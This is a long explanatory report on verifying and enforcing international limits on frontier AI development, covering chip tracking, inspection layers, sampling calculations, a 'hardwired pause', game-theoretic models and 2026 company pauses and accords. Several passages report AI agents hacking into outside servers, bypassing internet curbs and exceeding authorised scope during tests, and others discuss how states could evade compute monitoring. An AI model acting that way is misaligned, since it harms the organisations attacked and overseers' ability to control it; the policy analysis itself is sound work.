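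Frontier AI chips have so few suppliers that governments could record every new chip as it leaves the factory and halt production at any factory they could not monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can currently make these chips in secret, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide.

Finding chips already sold is considerably harder, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. For example, the United States updated its export controls in October 2023, and according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the update successfully defined which chips to restrict. But buyers who had been legally getting around the old definition then turned to smuggling.

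China has also made progress on its own. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its controls. But making a hundred thousand AI chips with high-bandwidth memory is much harder than making phone processors. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

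Large data centres are easy to spot. One with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts (roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling), so it needs large power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But developers can distribute training across several linked sites that work almost as one, and each site may look too small to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) likewise argues that anyone who wants to stop AI needs to target the chips.

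Counting chips does not show how well they are used. A better training method may fit in a few pages of code, and researchers can remember it. Outsiders also struggle to tell what a computation is for, since the same cluster may serve customers, analyse intelligence and train a new model. That is why Vaynman and Volpe's appendix rates high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

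### Finding out what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking the work a country declares and making sure no undeclared work exists, either in a known data centre or on hidden chips. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own, and limits its claims to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

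| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip logs traces of what it runs | Some features are already common, but their use for verification needs more research | A supplier or owner could tamper with the chip, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A device reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip | No proven way yet to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work |
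| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors estimate the total work done and compare it with the declared total | Could fit existing data centres, but inspectors also need a trusted cluster for analysis | Fake code and data could pass the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other or the records | Ready now | Some people lie well |
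| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal violations | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified. However, they expect that cheaters could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until substantial research is done, so only the last three layers are available for now.

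If six independent layers of verification each missed half of all violations, a violation would escape all six about 1.6% of the time. With three layers, the figure is 12.5%. Layers that rely on people may well fail together, because a government could give the work to a small, loyal team and keep that team away from interviewers. Defectors did expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after more than fifteen years, and a training run takes months.

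AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes another low-tech approach. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. They could probably enforce detailed rules that counting chips could not, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. But this would let auditors from a rival state see the inner workings of each country's companies.

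Scher and Thiergart explain how inspectors could check for a forbidden training run by compute accounting, which resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Inspectors would first count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately if they had physical access. New chips could later report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, although anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports.

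The data centre then keeps a record of all its work, and the inspectors repeat parts of that work on another computer to check that the results match. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the available computing time, too little remains for a large secret training run. The main difficulty is building a computer that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

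Engineers could also restrict how chips communicate. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but sending text answers to users takes very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but training methods that exchange less data could make the restriction less effective. A more ambitious option is a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip can work with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

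### Checking a sample

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed random checks of AI chips. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, and the owner would have to produce a training history that explained the fingerprints. Inspectors could then repeat parts of that history to see whether it was genuine.

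The formula for sampling nuclear containers, n = N × (1 − b^(1/k)), also applies to chips. N is now the number of registered chips, k is the number used in a forbidden run, and b is still the accepted chance of a miss.

If a training run uses 20,000 of a million registered chips, inspectors who check about 115 chips at random have a 90% chance of detecting it. The sample can be this small because a large run leaves evidence on thousands of chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them.

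A cheater could try to avoid detection by using 5,000 chips for four times as long. One round of 115 checks would then find the run only 44% of the time, but four rounds during the longer run would bring the chance back to 90%.

The calculation assumes that the chips' records are accurate. If a cheater can falsify them so well that only one in ten checks of a chip used in a violation exposes anything, inspectors need about 1,150 checks. If the falsification always works, no number of checks is enough. Chips that were used legitimately can also raise suspicion. If 1% of them have damaged or confusing records, a sample of 115 has about a 69% chance of including at least one, so inspectors need a way to resolve doubts without accusing a country each time.

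Checks based on a register would miss unregistered chips, much as inspections missed Iraq's undeclared buildings. In this example, a register that missed 2% of the chips could leave out enough for the whole training run. Fithian told Nautilus that AI chips are easy to trace because companies record expensive equipment in their accounts and on their tax returns. Those records should help to find privately owned chips, but a government planning to cheat can falsify its own records.

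### The secrets that inspectors could learn

The article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check a country's declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips the country has, how it connects them and how busy they are. Its rival could use this information to learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The rival might also learn how a leading company trains its models. The article draws on Coe and Vaynman's work, which describes this trade-off between transparency and security.

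According to the article, better analysis makes the trade-off worse. AI tools that can recognise a forbidden run in large volumes of computing records can also find secrets in them. Even a series of short reports that a data centre is complying could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst might combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use to work out when the next model is due. The rival can also keep the data and study them years later with better tools, so the inspected country cannot know how much it is giving away.

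Engineers hope to solve this with confidential computing, which some AI chips already include. The chip runs approved code in a protected area (a trusted execution environment) that even the data centre's owner can't read, then signs a report with a secret key. The signed report would serve the same purpose as the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory, because an inspector could use it to confirm that the work matched its declaration without seeing the model, the data or the code.

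Both sides would have to trust the chip, though, and China has reason to suspect one designed in America. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues want openly published security designs and methods for scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its design, but neither is developed enough to reassure two hostile governments.

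*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) covers chips that could also enforce a limit, for example by refusing to run without a current licence. It cites a review that found most such mechanisms were still policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. A remote off switch would give whoever controlled it power over another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the switch.

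Even a tamper-proof chip would not fully solve the timing problem. Annual rather than daily compliance reports would hide a laboratory's schedule, but a forbidden five-month training run could finish before the next report. The War on the Rocks article proposes that monitoring systems should have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can confirm what data the systems collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The idea is still useful because it gives engineers something specific to test before governments have to trust it.

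### How progress erodes a limit

A compute limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 20,000 chips would take almost five months to reach that limit. The table shows what it would take to get the same result later, using chips of the same speed for the same time.

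| When | FLOP needed | Chips needed | Random checks needed, out of a million chips, for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 20,000 | 115 |
| After three years, if the compute needed falls threefold a year | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 740 | 3,100 |
| After three years, if it falls sixfold a year | About 5 × 10²³ | 93 | 24,500 |
| After five years, if it falls threefold a year | About 4 × 10²³ | 82 | 27,700 |
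| After five years, if it falls sixfold a year | About 10²² | 3 | 536,000 |

After three years at the slower rate, the cluster would draw about a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary office building. The training run would also be far below the 10²⁶ limit, so it would be legal unless governments had lowered that limit.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which is a fall of roughly 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Both estimates are older than the latest models, which help researchers develop their successors, so even sixfold a year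 may not be an upper limit.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that the same discoveries usually make the largest training runs more productive too, so the frontier also advances. An agreement could therefore keep monitoring the largest projects and let older capabilities spread. This works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, for example because it would let a small group design a pathogen. It also works less well during a pause, when complying countries stay where they are and a cheater gets closer to overtaking them every year.

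*How to Catch a GPU* finds no particular cluster size at which chip tracking stops working, although evasion gets easier as fewer chips are needed. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing the survey, says every policy may still have a "breakdown point", a training run too small for any government to stop. Tracking more chipmaking equipment would help, but it would not catch a cheater who needs only a few dozen chips that are already in circulation.

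Governments could leave a margin by setting the limit well below the level they fear. *AI breakout time* borrows a measure from the 2015 deal with Iran. For AI, breakout time is how long a cheater would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. Because each new model speeds up work on the next, getting from 80% to 100% of the way to the dangerous level would take less time than from 60% to 80%. A pause that begins late therefore gives less warning of cheating.

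The warning time can also shrink while everyone complies. If countries keep buying chips during a pause, a country that hid the same share of its chips would have more of them and could finish a forbidden run sooner. A run that takes a year today would take six months if the hidden stock doubled, and two months if training also became three times as efficient.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the effect of growing compute on a pause between two leading powers. In one example, voluntary cooperation can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start. These numbers depend on assumed costs and national interests, so they can't be used to predict how long a real agreement would last. But Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause frontier development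 from 2035 to 2040, far longer than the agreements in this example last.

### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also make an existing model more capable by using more computation on each question. The model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 45 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. This involves no further training, so a limit on training compute would not apply.

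Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most planned rules assumed progress would come from ever larger training runs, just as companies were turning to inference-time "reasoning". *The Closing Window* rates the loss of control from this shift as almost impossible to reverse. Inference can only partly replace training, since extra attempts help little if the model never finds the answer or nobody can recognise it. But in programming, mathematics and hacking, the answers to many tasks are easy to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late, so governments would have to control its use.

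Developers can also disguise training as inference. In much recent training, they have a model attempt thousands of tasks, then adjust its weights to favour the successful attempts. The attempts look like ordinary use, so an inspector has to confirm that a data centre whose operator claims to be serving customers is not also being used to update a model.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes three measures, any of which might slow training substantially. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of computation, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy an unfinished training run. They could also recompute the answers a data centre sends out, to make sure that hidden data make up less than 0.01% of its output. According to the post, no known prototype meets any of these standards.

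Accounting for 95% of the work done by a million chips would still miss the equivalent of 50,000 chips. If a cheater could combine that capacity, it would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Nuclear accounting has the same problem at very large plants.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would rely more on the design of chips and less on monitoring how people use them. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Chips already in use would stay under supervision until the new ones replaced them.

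Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, summarised it that month in a Project Syndicate article, published in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They claim a pause in AI development could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Internationally run "scientific preserves" could keep some training-capable chips for research that the operators declare and make transparent.

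Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Some could run only approved models, or have a single model built into their circuits. The Toronto company Taalas already sells a chip with a small Meta model built in, the HC1. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, but nobody has independently confirmed the figure. The chip also has some ordinary memory for small add-ons that adjust the model, so the design is not completely fixed.

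Companies now have little reason to buy such chips because a better model soon makes them obsolete. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make the chips more attractive, since the approved models would stay current for longer.

The argument that limits would be hard to evade is based on the amount of hardware that training requires. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. To go significantly further, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to disguise what the chips were doing. Fithian adds that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to detect the training of a small model on a single computer.

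Whether this argument holds for a decade depends heavily on how much a pause slows research. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a result that now takes 100,000 chips would need only about two after ten years. It would still need at least 1,000 only if efficiency improved by no more than about 58% a year. A result that now takes a million chips would still need about 1,000 if efficiency doubled every year. A pause should slow these improvements, because researchers discover many of them through large experiments, but existing models could help them find others.

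Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that companies with approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them. Until inference-only chips replace the old stock, inspectors would also need the verification tools that are still being developed. Scher and Thiergart had already listed inference-only chips among the technologies that developers need to start work on early.

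A common objection to pauses is that chips would pile up during a pause and allow a sudden leap when it ended. This is known as compute overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines it by modelling a laboratory whose compute keeps growing while it waits. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.03 to the model's measure of accumulated risk but later avoids about 0.20. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk overall, because the laboratory is then waiting with a more dangerous AI system. The result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of development, so a very fast catch-up could be worse than the model predicts.

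The hardwired pause should leave a smaller overhang than an ordinary pause, because the stock of training-capable chips would shrink instead of growing. But it would leave plenty of computing power for inference, which people could use to get more out of the approved models. The plan would therefore restrain the development of new models much better than it would restrain AI progress overall.

The paper assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He cited the danger of authoritarian states building advanced AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Better inspections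 might weaken the first reason but would not affect the other two.

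## Would AI companies and governments keep to limits?

Better inspections can reassure governments that already want to limit AI, but they cannot create that willingness. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 RAND study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines both willingness and verification. It models two states that might each prefer mutual restraint to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but cannot directly see whether the other is complying.

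### Two rivals on the way to AGI

In the model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Cheating in secret lets a state gain while its rival still holds back, whereas the rival learns of an open race at once.

Companies would do most of the work an AI agreement would forbid, so a government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't prove to a rival that they are complying. RAND concludes that without domestic oversight, rivals can't credibly commit to restraint even if both want it. It therefore recommends treating chip registers, licences, data-centre audits and incident reports as part of national security.

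But oversight benefits a state only if its rival builds it too. In the base example of the compliance condition, permanent restraint is worth 30 to each party and an open race is worth 10. Suppose oversight lowers a state's payoff by 5, counting the secrets it exposes, and restraint works only if both states have it. If both build it, each gets 25. If only one does, they race anyway, and the state that built it gets 5. A state should then build oversight only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that its rival will do the same. If oversight lowers the payoff by 12, that chance must be at least 60%. Mutual doubt can therefore prevent a deal that both sides want. RAND suggests helping a rival to build its oversight, because the state that loses more from transparency determines whether restraint is feasible.

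In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, as h did in the compliance condition, but it does not deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first. Deterring that state requires detection, which becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI approaches because less time remains to punish a cheater.

If AGI's arrival would end the game whatever the parties had done, the chance that it arrives in any one year weakens deterrence, just as the risk of an American withdrawal did in the 2015 deal with Iran. In the base example, once that chance is above about 44% (an average wait of a little over two years), even certain detection fails to deter a patient government.

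According to RAND, only measures that tie a state's position after AGI to its earlier conduct may still deter cheating at that stage. For example, two governments could promise each other a share of AGI's benefits, worth 10 in the same units, and a state would forfeit its share if the other caught it cheating. A detection chance of about 20% would then be enough to deter cheating, even if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving each year.

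The promise depends on whoever has AGI honouring it, but a cheater that wins the race may not need anyone's permission to keep the benefits. The penalty would be more believable if it meant losing something the other side would still control, such as access to its markets or chip factories.

### How much would winning be worth?

Many sceptics think no penalty could outweigh what a company or government would gain by breaking the limits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper that treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the formula, which gives no weight to a disaster that would harm both countries.

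*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the disaster and still finds that it doesn't deter anyone. In a nuclear standoff, it calculates the gain that would justify a first strike as:

**V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is the attacker's loss from the strike itself and D is the damage from retaliation. With π = 0.5 and I = 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises V from 12 to 102, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the paper's model of the AGI race, D disappears from the calculation because a country that waits does not make the catastrophe any less likely. That may be true for one small competitor among many, but it is much less true for two leading countries that could agree to stop together.

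*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and the size of the lead affects their choices. The leading country can pause while it has the advantage, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the best outcome is for neither side to race, and that holding back is a viable choice for a single country.

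How long a country can hold back alone depends partly on how its rival makes progress. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower is six months behind and initially owes 81% of its progress to knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from a scenario, but they suggest a leader can safely pause alone for a limited time.

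Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) also disagree about the value of winning in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. James Fearon, whose bargaining model is described above, argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without a full rehearsal.

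The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose a plan by flipping a coin in private, which no AI could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into a city. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that a country that came second in the AGI race could still resist conquest and coercion over its vital interests.

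If Fearon is right, restraint is easier because there is less to gain from cheating, and complying while a rival cheats is less disastrous. But his argument is stronger on conquest than on economic competition, and nuclear deterrence does little to reassure a company that expects to lose its customers. As Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, leaders may also act on exaggerated beliefs about AGI. He advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces.

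Some people oppose limits because they think slowing down is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the worst period may be a long approach to AGI in which governments are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage answers that speed is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case also depends on the race being transparent, but competitors usually have good reasons to keep their progress secret.

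*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a better argument against slowing only one side. It argues that some domestic safety rules reduce the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the race, when a rival with a highly capable but less safe system can catch up. This is a reason to prefer a shared limit, but it doesn't show whether the parties would keep one.

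### What the companies have given up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, already contained a pledge similar to the Seoul commitments before sixteen AI companies signed them in 2024. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

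The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to continue. A company that stops alone loses customers and perhaps staff, and may not make the world much safer. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic could withdraw this one without breaking any rule or getting anyone's consent, because it had written the rule itself.

Several pauses followed that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe the company's first pauses. Anthropic reported its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured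 tests. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cover OpenAI's later measures.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training by trial and error that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
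| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned training run of that kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had better safeguards |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No end date announced |

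In each case the company chose when to stop and when to start again. METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, published investigations of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders can get access after an incident, but neither had an announced role in checking that training had stopped. OpenAI's staff could have reported a breach, but a competitor would have had to rely on the company's statement that training had stopped.

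A company that pauses after its own systems misbehave is protecting itself from further attacks, lawsuits and lost customers. To show restraint for a rival's sake, it would have to stop work it considered safe and profitable because the rival was stopping too. None of the companies that paused did this. Their pauses are good evidence that companies react to danger in their own laboratories, but weak evidence that they would keep a limit meant to protect everyone else. The companies also lost fairly little ground by pausing, since a two-week pause uses up about a thirteenth of a six-month lead.

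### When competitors agree to slow down

Employees had already explained why companies rarely go further. In July 2026, senior staff from several leading laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

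Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat.

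Only the promise about evaluators was specific. Evaluators could tell others what a company is doing, but they wouldn't oblige it to slow down. None of the replies set a limit on the pace of development. Even Amodei, the strongest supporter of pacing among the chief executives, rejected a full pause in November and wanted something much weaker than a ban on new frontier models.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, and that customers would get less for their subscriptions as a result. Their complaint states that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

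The plaintiffs object to private agreements between rival companies. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, as Huamani notes. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made a private agreement, and a few approving posts on social media may not be enough.

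If companies agree to limits, good intentions may not be enough to defend the agreement under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public. This legal risk lowers the value of mutual restraint, R, for companies that coordinate, and may discourage them from sharing the information they need to check on one another.

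Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem. CBS News reports that he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But permission to talk might not cover an agreement to slow down. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start building public confidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Each company can admit outside evaluators by itself, but a binding limit on several competitors would be much safer legally if the government imposed it.

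President Trump showed little interest in limiting AI. Tom's Hardware quotes him as calling the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". It also reports Chinese criticism of Amodei's essay, in which he said he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it has a guest list. Beijing has an interest in criticizing the plan, but China would also have little reason to accept a limit designed to keep it behind.

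### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

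The text first makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The table gives the rest as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

| Clause | What companies should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways | How much danger is too much |
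| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Whether the team can stop a project |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have someone independent assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, and who sees the findings |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | What happens if the committee does nothing |
| Regular meetings | Set standards and best practices together | Any deadline, and the antitrust question |
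| Future law | Accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into laws or regulations | Whether and when |

No clause in the Accord obliges a company to slow down, stay below a certain level of capability or stop a training run. Apart from the ban on unintended hacking, it is therefore hardly a restraint agreement. Nvidia's signature adds little, because the four layers of control concern AI models and do not cover who may buy chips. Basu (2026) summarises the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

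Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* replies that nothing in it legally compels the companies to change or alters their commercial incentives. Its author worked on agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, and the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord instead says that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, so nobody could ever show that a company had breached it. The signers use "will" only when they promise to meet.

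The text is slightly firmer than this criticism suggests, since it ends by saying that the companies "are committed" to the controls whether or not the law requires them. But it contains no penalty. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could hire a lenient evaluator and still claim to comply.

The case for the Accord is that companies must build controls before there is anything to inspect. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had now accepted several layers of audit and review. If Congress required the outside audits by law, they could provide some of the domestic oversight that RAND considers necessary for an international deal. The ozone treaties also began with easy duties and later became demanding, but they soon had fixed targets and trade restrictions,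 which the Accord lacks.

Its supporters also have to explain who would take the next step. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The Accord relies more than that scheme on companies policing themselves, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. He also told it to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it may not be the body most likely to propose a limit.

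### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country appears to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they probably gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement included no way to check whether they kept it.

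After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. By the start of December, the two governments had not announced a shared limit on developing AI.

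An incident channel can still be useful. If an AI system escapes from a laboratory and attacks computers abroad, an early warning could prevent the victim from mistaking the accident for an attack by the other government. Both sides gain from such warnings even while they race, so a channel is much easier to agree on than a limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research group, recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. It also wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research.

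In their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a treaty on AI models could follow. They place AI in their "dead zone" and reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They point out that nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces when they visit a power station.

One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members could require military systems to use separate hardware, special safety procedures or a digital marker that others can verify. Companies might join to earn higher prices from governments, keep access to valuable markets and get help with the cost of complying. The cartel would make later agreements on weapons easier to check, but it would not restrain the training of more capable models. Competitors that agreed on standards might also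 face antitrust claims like those in California.

Brundage is more hopeful about the largest systems because they need many advanced chips, which only a few suppliers provide. He suggests making access to new chips, design tools and large cloud services conditional on independent audits. A company or country that refused could face tariffs, lose its supplies or have its chips switched off remotely. In the compliance condition, this lowers P for a cheater, and also lowers T if a lack of chips delays its project. But the threat works best on those who depend on foreign chips, and it gives China a reason to make its own. It restrains the United States only if another country controls something that American companies need.

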